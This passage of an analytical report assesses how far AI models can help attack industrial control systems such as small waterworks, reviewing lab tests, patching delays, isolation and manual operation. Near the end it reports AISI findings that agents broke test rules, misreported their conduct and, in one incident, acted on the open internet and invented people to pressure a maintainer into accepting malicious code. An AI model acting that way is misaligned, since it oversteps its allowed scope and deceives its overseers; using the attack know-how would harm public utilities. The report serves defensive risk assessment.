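An attacker who wants that particular plant cannot move on to an easier target. A state preparing to cut off water near a military base would have to steal a login, deceive an employee or find a flaw in the gateway. New flaws would then be more useful to that attacker than they are today. The attacker would probably look first at the gateway and the firewall, because they are reachable from the internet and run the kind of software that AI already searches well. A flaw in the controller's firmware would be useful only after the attacker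 got past them, and even then the attacker might not need it if the controller accepted commands from anyone on the plant network.

Sylvanite's attack fits this pattern, as does the failed login in Mexico, where an attacker who knew of an undisclosed flaw in the server might have succeeded. Neither case shows that better security caused attackers to switch to zero-days. Attackers have used edge-device flaws for years because one flaw can give them access to many companies at once, including those with weak passwords.

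The shift is likely to be slow and uneven because total exposure is hardly falling, though some countries and products have improved. Censys reports that Europe's share of exposed industrial hosts fell from 36.5 percent in 2024 to 32 percent in early 2026, which implies a drop from about 47,000 hosts to 43,000. France, Italy and Belgium accounted for most of the decline. Censys mentions European security law as a possible reason but says its data cannot establish the cause. The number of exposed Rockwell addresses in the United States fell by about a quarter between April and July, though Cheek warns that intermittent connections could explain part of the drop.

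Telephone companies could help close off exposed devices faster. Five of them carry 36 percent of the exposed Siemens services that Modat found, so a few firms could close off more devices than thousands of letters to owners would. If they did, there would probably be fewer attacks overall and zero-days would make up a larger share of those that remained, so a rise in that share would be partly a sign of success.

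Closing the easy routes is worthwhile even though attackers may respond by switching to new flaws. That possibility is a reason to start searching gateways for flaws and patching them now, before more plants depend on them. Today's attackers rarely need AI discovery because they have so many easy targets, so their current habits are a weak reason to ignore it.

### Incident data that would settle the matter

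Better evidence would require investigators to record separately how the attacker entered the organisation, crossed from the office network to the plant, and gained control of the equipment. For each stage, they would record whether the attacker used a legitimate function, a stolen or default password, a published flaw or a zero-day. For a published flaw, they would also record when a patch became available, to distinguish plants that ignored the patch for years from plants attacked within days of its release.

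The records would also have to include failed attempts. A list of control-system breaches would omit the Mexican utility, although its case shows both what AI could do and what stopped it. Where possible, investigators would note whether AI wrote the attackers' software or chose their target. Recovered scripts and chat histories can show this, as they did for Gambit, but most victims will never obtain them.

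Incident counts would be more informative alongside a count of the plants at risk. The most useful comparison would be between plants that have closed the easy routes in and similar plants that have not. If attackers rarely got into the better-defended plants, and zero-day attacks there stayed rare as AI models improved, there would be a strong case that AI-driven discovery changes little. A growing number of zero-day attacks on those plants would give Nozomi and others who expect attackers to gain much better support than they have now. The number of zero-day attacks matters as well as their share of all attacks, because removing the easy attacks would raise that share even if attackers used no more zero-days than before.

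Investigators would also have to report how often they could not determine how the attackers got in. Leaving these cases out would exaggerate the share of attacks that used known weaknesses, because a default password is easy to recognise, while an attack through an unknown flaw may leave few traces. Even specialists took months to find one of the routes used in the Polish attacks, and a small waterworks that replaces its broken controller and returns to normal the next day may never investigate.

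## How far AI can carry an attack on industrial equipment

Once inside a network, an attacker still has to find the industrial equipment, take control of it and make it do something harmful. In laboratory tests covering all of these steps, AI models have reached control networks, run their own code on a real PLC and held simulated processes in harmful states, though in several tests nobody was trying to stop them.

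### Reaching, stopping and steering a controller

Suppose an intruder on the small waterworks' network wants to flood the storage tank. The intruder must first exchange valid messages with the controller. This requires using the right protocol as well as knowing the controller's network address, because manufacturers use different protocols and the controller ignores messages it cannot interpret.

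Stopping the controller is often the easiest harm to do from there, because a computer can fail in many ways and the intruder needs only one. In July 2026, attackers disabled controllers at waterworks by changing passwords and disconnecting devices, which takes no knowledge of pumps or chlorine. Staff tend to notice when a controller stops, and at many plants they can run the process by hand.

Steering the process towards a chosen result is harder. A controller stores many values, and only a few of them affect the pump. Even if the intruder starts the pump, the controller may stop it again as soon as the sensor reports a full tank. To flood the tank, the intruder has to keep the pump running despite the control logic and any high-level cut-off.

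Damaging equipment takes more knowledge than reaching its controller, such as what a pump cannot withstand and how an independent safety system would respond. Stuxnet's developers had that knowledge. The Triton attackers got malware onto a plant's safety controllers but caused only a shutdown. An AI model reaching a controller in a test is therefore weak evidence that it could damage a plant.

### Through the office network

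The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising or measuring attacks) to measure the early steps of an attack. Its industrial range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attempt to disrupt a power plant's control software, according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance*.

The first version of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested could not complete Cooling Tower, which has only seven steps. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* cautions that the failure does not necessarily mean the model is bad at attacking operational technology (OT). The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed in the IT part. Neither model got far enough to show what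 it could do with the control system.

A version of Mythos Preview saved later in its development completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, describes this as the first time any model had done so. The same version completed AISI's other range, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for the earlier version. AISI estimates that this attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

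Ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate precisely. By a standard statistical calculation, 3 successes in 10 are consistent with a true rate between about 7 and 65 percent. The result may also understate the model's ability, because AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) and expects that a higher limit would have produced better results.

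However, both ranges were easier than a well-run company network. The model started with network access, faced no active defenders, and was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. Cooling Tower therefore most closely resembles a plant with an intruder already in its network and nobody monitoring it. Many small waterworks probably fit that description.

Booz Allen went further in October 2026 by including physical equipment. In *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, Townsend (2026) reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios in the company's isolated OT laboratory. Starting from a compromised network perimeter, the models reached an industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. They also adapted when blocked and moved physical equipment within minutes.

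Daws (2026), in *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes*, says the 16 minutes covered both breaching the network and manipulating the equipment, while Townsend says they covered only getting from the perimeter to the control network. If Townsend's account is correct, a defender would have more time to respond before the equipment was manipulated.

These tests are the strongest published evidence that a model can start at the edge of a network and go on to move machinery, but they are weaker evidence of how reliably it can do so. A model can meet every objective and still fail in some attempts, and moving equipment does not necessarily break it. Booz Allen also designed the scenarios and has a commercial interest in the result. Its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises more than 200 OT security specialists and three OT laboratories to industrial customers.

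In Mexico, by contrast, Claude found a route towards the water utility's control system but failed to guess a password. The laboratory results suggest that newer models would get past more such obstacles, although they are no better than anyone else at guessing a good password.

### Taking over a controller

Forescout tested a narrower and more technical task, which was whether AI could adapt a working exploit for one PLC to a similar model. Both controllers are made by the German company WAGO, and the exploit, which Forescout's researchers already had, uses a known flaw in a software component that several products share. The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude the original exploit, the second controller's firmware without its source code, and access to that controller.

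Claude produced a version that crashed the second controller, but making it run the attacker's code took much longer. Claude pursued false leads and analysed unrelated parts of the firmware, and one session produced an exploit that did not work. The researchers switched from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the more capable Claude Opus 4.6, told it where the flaw was, and helped it interpret parts of the firmware. With this help, Claude found out why its code kept disappearing before the controller could run it.

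The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in model usage charges. These figures exclude the earlier sessions and the researchers' time. After the breakthrough, Claude needed only 12 minutes to produce two harmless demonstrations that the controller was running Claude's code.

The researchers then asked Claude to turn the demonstrations into software for controlling the PLC remotely. One of its attempts overwrote permanent memory and ruined the device. At a waterworks, the same mistake could leave staff without automatic control of the pump until they replaced the controller. That might satisfy an attacker who wanted to cause a stoppage, but one who wanted long-term control of the pump would have failed.

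Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have adapted the exploit faster and more cheaply without AI, and without destroying the controller. Jones (2026) reported the experiment in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, with a summary saying that Claude could help hackers develop attacks on PLCs that water utilities use. The summary is accurate, but readers could easily take it to mean that Claude makes such attacks easy, when an expert had to intervene repeatedly in this test to get it working.

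The experiment covered one exploit and one target, so it cannot give a success rate. It also measured control over a device rather than over an industrial process. In earlier research, Forescout extended the original exploit to show how an intruder might defeat a movable bridge's safety system, which took substantial further expertise. Forescout expects the cost per device to fall as models improve. The 12 minutes give this some support, since Claude worked quickly once it understood the target.

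### From a controller to a physical effect

The most detailed evidence on steering a process comes from *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which connected industrial controllers (PLCs) from Siemens, Schneider Electric, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi to a computer that simulated a physical process. The simulation sent sensor readings to the controller and responded to its commands, so the AI agents worked with real hardware but could not injure anyone or damage a plant.

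The four simulated processes were a tank that fills and drains, a heater, a tank in which level and temperature affect each other, and a set of four connected tanks. For each process, the researchers defined a harmful state, such as an overfull tank, which the agent had to maintain for 30 seconds. They gave the agent the controller's address, a description of the process, the goal and some live readings. The agent had an hour and 100 actions to work out how to communicate with the controller and which of its stored values mattered.

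The researchers scored each run from independent records of the network, the controller and the simulated process, and ignored the agents' own claims of success. They tested five models three times on each of the 16 combinations of controller and process, for a total of 240 runs. In 75 of them (31 percent), the agent maintained the harmful state for the required time.

| Model | Successful runs, out of 48 | Combinations solved at least once, out of 16 |
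|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 38 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 | 10 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 9 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 3 |

GPT-5.5 did far better than the other models, but it succeeded in all three attempts on only 9 of the 16 combinations. The researchers counted refusals as failures, so some of the other models may have scored below their actual ability.

In 98 runs, the agent failed to read any data from the controller. All but two of these failures involved the Beckhoff and Mitsubishi devices, and only GPT-5.5 and Gemini ever read data from those. The researchers had only one controller of each make, so the cause could be the protocol, the way each device sets up a connection, or the software available for communicating with it. When they put all four processes on a software controller with a single common protocol, the agent changed a value that affected the process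 in all 60 runs. An unusual protocol therefore delays an attack but is a poor substitute for access control.

In another 62 runs, the agent changed a relevant value but could not maintain the harmful state, though 40 of these runs pushed the process into a warning condition for at least five seconds. Among runs that changed a relevant value, 25 of 34 succeeded with the single tank, but only 11 of 33 succeeded with the four connected tanks, where the agent had to overfill one tank while keeping another within a narrow range.

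GPT-5.5, the strongest model, changed a relevant value in 40 runs and achieved the full effect in 38 of them. The other four models together achieved it in 37 of 97 such runs. GPT-5.5 failed more often at getting a working connection to the controller than at handling the physics. These results are the best evidence so far against the view that plants are safe from AI-assisted attackers who know nothing about the process.

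However, the simulated processes were much simpler than a refinery, and each had a single controller. Engineers have used the four-tank arrangement as a laboratory exercise for more than 25 years, so the models' training data probably included similar problems. The researchers had also deliberately left the controllers open to changes.

The protection in these plants was also weak. It had gaps, and it was part of the same control program that the agents were interfering with. In the heated tank, the program responded to a high water level by adjusting the flow of water but not the heater, so the agents could keep the tank both too full and too hot. An independent safety system that checked for this combination might have prevented it, and Zhou and colleagues recommend such systems where the consequences of failure justify them.

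Giving the agents more detailed readings of the process also raised their successes from 38 to 57 in 90 matched pairs of runs. An intruder who takes over the waterworks' operator display gets the readings along with the controls, so a read-only connection is a safer way to let people monitor a plant from outside.

### Whether a model can supply the process knowledge

PLCBench seems to contradict the Dragos analyst Jimmy Wylie, who tried to recreate the FrostyGoop malware with AI assistants and concluded that attackers still need as much expertise as before. IIoT World reports that the assistants, which included Claude, struggled with the finer details of specialised industrial protocols, and that an attacker would still need to build a test system and design the attack for a specific plant.

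Part of the disagreement probably comes from what the models had to work with. An assistant that writes code for someone else cannot see how the target responds, so the person has to supply that knowledge or build something to test the code on. The PLCBench agents could change a value, observe the process and try again because the researchers had given them a test system. GPT-5.5 and the other PLCBench models may also have been stronger than the assistants available to Wylie.

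His conclusion still applies to an attacker who has to prepare malware in advance, such as for a site with no internet connection, as Stuxnet's developers did. It is less reassuring for internet-exposed devices, where an agent could test its attack on the plant itself.

An older experiment shows how much AI can help when experts prepare the work. In summer 2025, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, had Claude Sonnet 4 recreate cyberattacks on a detailed model of a water treatment plant. Defenders recreate attacks to find out what their monitoring misses, then repeat them after making changes. The laboratory estimates that the reconstruction took three hours instead of several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*.

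The researchers had built tools that let Claude carry out difficult actions with a simple request. When one of these tools failed, Claude found another known technique for the same purpose. The people who ran the project estimated that using Claude saved several weeks, but Anthropic, which sells Claude, gives no success rate. The experiment supports the claim that AI speeds up attack rehearsals for a skilled team. It is weak evidence that an unskilled person could attack a waterworks, because experts chose the attacks and built the tools.

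### Gaps between the tests

The tests cover different parts of an attack, and they differ in how much help the model had at the start.

| Test | What the model started with | Furthest result |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling Tower range | Access to a simulated network | A completed attack on a simulated control system |
| Eight laboratory scenarios | A compromised network perimeter | Movement of physical equipment |
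| Transfer of a WAGO exploit | A working exploit for a similar PLC, and expert help | Its own code running on a real PLC |
| PLCBench | A network connection to a real PLC | A simulated process held in a harmful state for 30 seconds |
| Water plant rehearsal | Tools built by researchers | A recreated attack on a model plant |

Combining these results into one complete attack would be misleading, because different models produced them under different conditions. GPT-5.5 did very well on PLCBench but failed Cooling Tower before it reached the industrial equipment, so its skill with controllers would not have helped it attack a plant through the office network.

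None of the results in the table involves deliberate, lasting damage to industrial machinery. The WAGO controller was ruined by accident. A model that could hold a real process in a bad state for long enough would probably cause some damage, such as an overflowing tank. Destroying a turbine or causing an explosion is harder, because the attacker has to defeat protection that engineers designed for that machine.

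In a laboratory, a model can also fail without consequences. Zhou and colleagues restored the controller and the process to a known condition before every run. In a working plant, a wrong guess could stop the process, trip the safety system or alert the staff, and the attacker might not get a second chance. The study did not include operators who could respond. Someone watching the tank level might have intervened during the 30 seconds, although small waterworks usually have no staff on site at night.

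How much this unreliability protects a plant depends on the attacker. A state that wants to disable a particular power station at a set time cannot rely on a method that fails in two runs out of three, but an opportunist with thousands of exposed controllers to choose from could accept that failure rate. Failed attempts could also be harmful, since an agent that does not know what a value does may stop the pump while trying to find out.

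### Results from newer models

Companies have since replaced most of the models in these tests. Forescout's experiment used Claude 4.6 models and the water plant rehearsal used an even older one, so the models' failures are a poor guide to what an attacker could do at the end of 2026. Their successes remain better evidence, because later models can usually do at least as well.

The first Cooling Tower attempts failed in the office network, and the newest results concern networks of that kind. In December 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, a simulated enterprise network that AISI had hardened against attack. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that AISI had not planted a route for the models to find. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, identifies the models as GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra and describes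 the range as the most difficult that AISI had built. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

This result weakens the objection that the earlier range results came from networks that were too easy. It also means that a plant should not rely on its office network to stop an AI-assisted intruder, even if that network is fairly well secured. The result is only indirect evidence about industrial equipment, but models that get through the office network more often will have more chances to attack the controllers behind it.

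Booz Allen's ranking of models has changed in the same direction. The 28 October update (Booz Allen, 2026) covered 30 models, up from 18 in September, and put Claude Opus 5 first. The model gained full administrative control of an office-type test network in every attempt, whether or not it started with login credentials.

The software around a model can matter as much as the model. Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, reports that only Claude Mythos completed the attack on a live network in Booz Allen's original test of 18 models. He reports that a cheap harness, the software that helps a model carry out a long task, then closed the gap. A weak score in an industrial test may therefore reflect the tools the researchers supplied as much as the model. Zhou and colleagues gave all five of their models the same harness, which makes the comparison fair but does not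 show what each could do with better support.

Attackers can run open-weight models without a company monitoring their requests. GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model that runs on users' own computers, scored 70 for carrying out attacks in Booz Allen's October ranking, compared with 86 for the best American model. The previous highest Chinese score was 47. AISI estimates that open-weight models are about seven months behind the leading models at attacking its simulated company network, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

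If the same gap applied to Cooling Tower, an open-weight model could complete it around December 2026, seven months after Mythos Preview did. This is a rough guess, because AISI measured the gap on a single office network, which it regards as weaker evidence than its larger set of short tasks. Open-weight models may also be further behind with industrial controllers. In PLCBench, DeepSeek V4 Pro pushed the process into a warning condition in 20 runs but maintained the harmful state in only 5.

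## Whether plants can test and repair their systems in time

A flaw is most dangerous between the day an attacker can exploit it and the day the plant installs a patch or blocks network access to the device. AI shortens the time an attacker needs to prepare more than it shortens the time the plant spends testing the patch and waiting for an outage to install it.

### From a report to a repaired plant

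Suppose a researcher reports a flaw in the controller a water company uses at its wells. The manufacturer's engineers first have to confirm it by reproducing the fault and working out which models and versions contain it. They then write a patch and check that it breaks nothing else. AI can help with both confirming and patching flaws, although DARPA's contest tested this only on open-source software.

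The water company then does its own tests, ideally on a spare controller loaded with the plant's control logic. The new firmware might run that logic slightly more slowly or handle a message from the operator display differently. If the tests succeed, engineers install the patch at the next planned outage and keep the old version ready in case the pump doesn't restart properly.

Most published times for these stages are estimates. Nozomi Networks estimates that the manufacturer needs weeks or months. It says that safety reviews at the plant, and a regulator's approval in some sectors, can add months more. For comparison, Nozomi says a Windows patch typically reaches 90 percent of computers in about seven days.

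Investigations of real attacks provide some firmer evidence. Dragos' *Launched*, a summary of the company's annual report on 2025, describes several cases in which Dragos told a manufacturer about a flaw that attackers were already using, then waited more than 90 days for a public warning while attacks continued elsewhere. A legal deadline for such warnings could shorten that wait, but it would not bring forward the plant's next maintenance outage.

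Some equipment never gets a patch because the manufacturer has closed, has ended support, or does not consider the flaw worth fixing. Dragos found that 25 percent of the advisories it reviewed for 2025 offered neither a patch nor any other way to reduce the risk.

Researchers have tried to repair controllers without waiting for an outage. *ICSPatch* (2022) describes a prototype that repairs a controller's program while it runs, using moments when the processor is idle. The prototype usually located the flaw in under a minute, and the repair slowed the program by microseconds. But it repairs control logic, not the manufacturer's firmware, and a careful operator would still test the repair before letting it control a pump.

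### How faster exploits change the exposure

A hypothetical regional water company has 200 identical controllers. It needs 30 days to test a patch and shuts its plants down for maintenance every 180 days. If the patch appears at a random point in that cycle, the company waits between 0 and 180 days after testing for the next shutdown. It therefore installs the patch after 120 days on average and 210 days at worst. An attacker who develops an exploit before then can use it while the controllers are still unpatched.

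Attackers begin work when the patch appears, because it gives them clues to the flaw. If they need 60 days to build an exploit, the company installs the patch first in one case out of six. In the other five, its controllers are exposed for 75 days on average, so the average across all six cases is 62.5 days. If AI cuts the attackers' work to one day, the company never installs the patch first, and the average exposure rises to 119 days.

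| Time attackers need | Time between outages | Average time to installation | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 180 days | 120 days | 62.5 days |
| 60 days | 90 days | 75 days | 20 days |
| 1 day | 180 days | 120 days | 119 days |
| 1 day | 90 days | 75 days | 74 days |

Doubling the number of outages would not fully make up for the faster attackers, since exposure would still last 74 days, compared with the original 62.5. But further gains in the attackers' speed would hardly matter, because cutting their work from a day to an hour would add less than a day of exposure.

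Isolating controllers reduces exposure much more than faster patching does. With fast attackers, the 200 controllers have a combined exposure of 23,800 device-days, where a device-day is one controller exposed for one day. If the company isolates 180 of them so that attackers cannot reach them, the total falls to 2,380 device-days even if it patches no faster. To match that by patching alone, the company would have to install patches in about 13 days on average, less than half the time it needs for testing.

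The example assumes that attackers start only when the patch appears, but Nozomi reports that exploitation now begins, on average, before a patch is public. In that case the company is exposed for the full 120 days plus the attackers' head start. With a head start of 90 days, as in the cases Dragos described, the average exposure would be 210 days.

One day is also realistic for only some kinds of software. Nozomi cites tests in which a restricted AI model produced working exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed flaws in the core of Windows within hours, at roughly $2,000 each. Many operator displays run on Windows. Controller firmware still takes longer. Forescout's researchers had to help Claude repeatedly over several days to adapt a single exploit.

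The wait for a patch can differ widely from the average, depending on when the patch arrives. A patch that arrives 30 days before an outage is installed after 30 days, but one that arrives a day later has to wait 209 days. In the second case, the company might do better to postpone the outage by a day. A failed test can also make a patch miss an outage, which adds another 180 days. A waterworks with a full tank may be able to stop one controller for an hour without waiting for a planned outage, but a refinery usually cannot.

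The calculation for isolation is the most optimistic part because it assumes that isolation is perfect. If one in ten of the supposedly isolated controllers were still reachable, perhaps through a forgotten modem, the exposure would be 4,522 device-days, nearly twice as much. The total also counts every controller equally, so it would be the same even if the 20 exposed controllers ran the company's largest wells.

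### Which flaws to repair first

Operators receive too many warnings to treat them all as urgent. CISA published 508 advisories on industrial products in 2025, a fifth more than in 2024, according to a press release from the industrial security company EmberOT, *ICS/OT Vulnerability Intelligence Report Highlights Gap Between Severity Scores and Real-World Exploitation* (2026).

Public severity scores are of limited help. They don't account for what a device does in a particular plant, and Dragos judged 25 percent of those published for industrial flaws in 2025 to be incorrect. NIST no longer scores many new flaws. Since April 2026, its analysts have covered only flaws that attackers are known to use and flaws in federal government software or certain critical software. Nozomi cites industry estimates that these make up 15 to 20 percent of the expected total.

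An operator can instead ask whether an attacker could reach the device, and what the attacker could then do to the process. The two answers can produce a very different order from the severity scores, as in this invented list for a waterworks:

| Flaw | Who could reach it | Possible effect | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate flaw in the remote maintenance gateway | Anyone on the internet | Access to the whole control network | Patch at once |
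| Severe flaw in the chlorine controller | Anyone on the office network | Unsafe water | Isolate at once, patch at the next outage |
| Severe flaw in a device that records tank levels for annual reports | Only someone already in the control network | Wrong figures in a report | Patch when convenient, or never |

Dragos sorts flaws in a similar way. In 2025, it considered 3 percent urgent, 71 percent able to wait for the next maintenance period or a compensating control, and 27 percent not worth the effort (the shares are rounded).

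Forescout recommends a third test, how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw. In the past this would have removed most flaws from the urgent list. EmberOT found confirmed attacks using only 29, or 1.3 percent, of the 2,203 industrial flaws rated high or critical in 2024 and 2025. But some attacks go unrecognised, and the figure comes from a period when exploits took more skill to build. A flaw's reachability and its effect on the process are safer grounds for postponing a repair, because they depend on the plant rather than the attacker's ability.

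A patch alone adds little protection to a controller that accepts commands from anyone on its network, so restricting access should come first. Forescout points out, however, that running code on a controller can give an attacker deeper control than ordinary commands do, including over safety logic. A firmware flaw is therefore more urgent to fix in a controller that also performs safety functions.

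None of this works for a device the operator has forgotten. *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey in which 68 percent of critical infrastructure leaders could not see every connected asset. A complete list of equipment would probably help many operators more than a better ranking method.

### What compensating controls can and cannot do

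Nozomi recommends virtual patching, in which a firewall or sensor recognises and blocks attempts to exploit a particular flaw. Nobody has to change the controller, so the plant can keep running. The method only works once somebody has written a rule for the flaw, and only on traffic that passes through the firewall. A contractor who connects an infected laptop behind the firewall would bypass it.

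Isolating a controller protects it more broadly than patching it. A patch removes only the flaws its author knew about, but if outsiders cannot send messages to the controller, they cannot easily exploit even the flaws that nobody has found yet. This is a strong reason to isolate equipment even when a patch is available.

Isolation protects much less against an intruder who logs in as an authorised user. Stolen remote-access credentials played a part in 73 percent of all incidents Dragos has investigated. The firewall also needs prompt patching.

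Some security controls are documented but don't fully work in practice. Dragos found poor separation between office and industrial networks in 81 percent of its assessments, and adequate monitoring of the industrial network in only 46 percent. SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report* found monitoring on fewer than 10 percent of industrial networks worldwide. Dragos's clients already pay for security advice, which may explain much of the difference. In 56 percent of Dragos's penetration tests, its testers misused software already on the network without setting off an alarm. Nozomi therefore suggests measuring how long a plant takes, after learning of a flaw, to patch it or put a *verified* compensating control in place.

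Even good controls may only delay an intruder. SANS reports that the same intrusions were slower and easier to detect and manage at sites with well-designed networks. The delay helps if somebody notices the intrusion and can disconnect the affected equipment, so a small waterworks with nobody on duty at night would benefit less.

John Strand of Black Hills Information Security objects that such advice often ignores the conditions in old plants. He says some systems cannot be isolated without serious operational problems (quoted in The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*). The last 20 controllers in the invented example might be among them. The water company could still switch off functions it does not use, monitor those controllers more closely, and add a mechanical cut-off that stops the pump when the tank is full.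 It could also replace those controllers first.

### Why AI agents belong on copies

Operators and manufacturers can use AI to find flaws before attackers do, but a careless search could cause the outage they want to prevent. An ordinary network scan can disrupt an older plant, and an agent searching for flaws goes further by deliberately sending input that might make a device fail. In Forescout's experiment, an AI-written test ruined the controller. Forescout is more immediately worried about an authorised agent making such a mistake than about an agent attacking a controller on its own initiative.

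Agents should therefore work on copies of the equipment, so that destroying one doesn't interrupt the town's water supply. The cheapest copy is the device's firmware running on an ordinary computer that imitates the hardware. A spare controller on a bench is more realistic, and engineers can connect it to a simulated process to see what a controller crash would do to a tank, for example.

CISA, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and seven other agencies recommend a similar sequence in *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (2025). Operators should begin with simple test systems, move on to realistic ones that include actual hardware, and only then try the AI in production. The guidance is mainly for operators who want AI to help run or monitor a plant, but its advice on testing also suits AI that searches for flaws.

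The agencies write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial environments, because the models can invent plausible but false information. They also want operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is involved, and to make sure the plant can return to ordinary automation or manual control if the AI fails.

CISA and ASD's ACSC also prefer that the plant send data out to an AI system instead of giving the system permanent access to the control network. An agent could then study a copy of the control logic and settings without any connection to the pump. The copy needs protection, because network diagrams and control logic are very useful to attackers.

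A test on a copy of the control system cannot prove the plant is safe, because the controllers in the field may have different settings. Engineers can check the most serious findings on the installed equipment during an outage, when a crash would do less harm.

### Agents that break the rules of a test

A test copy protects the plant only if the agent cannot reach the real equipment from it. Telling the agent to stay within the copy is not enough, judging by AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. AISI examined tests in which models had to find text hidden in a simulated computer system while following stated rules. An automated monitor flagged runs in which a model did something forbidden or went outside the scope of the task.

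All five models tried this in some runs, although nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. AISI regards its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. If the same rates applied on an industrial test bench and each run were independent, 20 runs of an agent would have an 80 to 95 percent chance of including at least one attempt to break the rules.

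The more capable models did not break the rules more often, so AISI thinks training methods matter more than ability. It also found that asking a model about its behaviour was an unreliable check, because the answers did not consistently disclose the rule-breaking and described it as wrong less than half the time. Reading the models' written reasoning was unreliable too. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 left no written reasoning in 87 percent of its cheating cases.

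A more serious case followed in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber test that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the open internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst instance, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm. Its security staff stopped the tests within about an hour of an alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

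The conditions were unusually permissive. AISI had given the agents internet access, switched off the AI companies' misuse filters and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible without going out of bounds. An operator using an ordinary commercial model would probably see such behaviour less often. But an agent searching a well-made controller may also face an impossible task, because there may be no flaw to find.

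AISI now plans to require a reason for each grant of internet access, monitor its tests as they run, and assume that a capable model may go beyond its instructions. For an industrial test bench, the equivalent would be a network with no route to the plant, passwords that the plant does not use, and a person who watches the agent and can cut it off.

### Running the plant by hand

If an attack gets past these defences, the plant may have to run without its controllers. At a waterworks, staff would read the level from a gauge on the tank, start the pump with a switch that bypasses the controller, and measure the chlorine themselves. They would need instruments the attackers cannot alter and enough trained people to cover night shifts. Some processes, such as protecting electrical equipment, happen far too fast for people to take over.

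Only 15 percent of respondents to the 2026 SANS survey said their critical processes could fully sustain safe manual production for more than 48 hours, according to *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026). Another 34 percent said their processes could do so partially, and 40 percent did not know.

Recovery often takes much longer than 48 hours. According to Hinton, 31 percent of the ransomware incidents in the survey put a facility or system out of action for eight to 30 days, and a further 11 percent did so for one to three months. Not all of those systems were essential to production, so fewer plants would have needed manual operation for that long. Michael Hoffman, writing for SANS, reports that organisations in the 2025 survey took more than a month to fully deal with almost 20 percent of incidents.

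Security leaders were more optimistic in a separate, smaller SANS survey. All who answered expected production to continue if attackers took over the company's office systems. Sixty-two percent expected to rely on manual controls for a time, and the rest expected the control systems to keep working in isolation. The two surveys are not directly comparable, because losing the office network is less serious than losing the control system. But the leaders' confidence was largely untested, since only 58 percent of their incident exercises required the plant managers and frontline operators who would run the process by hand to take part.

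A written plan is not enough either. In 2023, SANS found that 56 percent of organisations had documented and practised a plan for reduced or manual operation. SANS asked a different question in 2026, so the figures do not show a decline, but they suggest that many plans would not last two days. Manual operation may also depend on very few people. In 2026, 68 percent of respondents said that losing one or two key employees would delay their response to an incident or put it at severe risk. CISA and its partners say that heavy reliance on AI could also erode the manual skills that staff need when the AI fails.

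Being able to run a plant by hand can also speed up patching. If the water company in the example could operate each site manually while engineers updated its controller, it could install a patch as soon as the 30 days of testing ended, without waiting for a planned outage. This would cut the average exposure to fast attackers from 119 days to 29. The 40 percent of respondents who do not know whether their plants can run manually could find out through a supervised drill, starting with a few hours at one site. They could also install any waiting patches while the controller is off during the drill.

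## Who should have the tools and who should be told of the flaws

Plants take months to install a patch, so they benefit if manufacturers find flaws well before attackers can run the same search. AI companies have tried to provide that head start by limiting who may use their strongest models for security work. Whoever finds a flaw has to decide whom to warn before a patch is ready, since anyone they warn could help with the repair but could also leak the news.

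### How the companies control access

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 with 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. None of the 11 was a utility or a manufacturer of industrial controllers. More than 40 other organisations got access, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in free use of the model.

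The June expansion added power and water organisations. According to Anthropic, many of the roughly 150 newcomers maintain software that other organisations rely on, and a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. But Anthropic did not name them, as ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* points out, so outsiders know of few industrial members besides Dragos. The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, including vehicle software, says it has taken part from the start.

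In October Anthropic opened a wider programme with three levels of access, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
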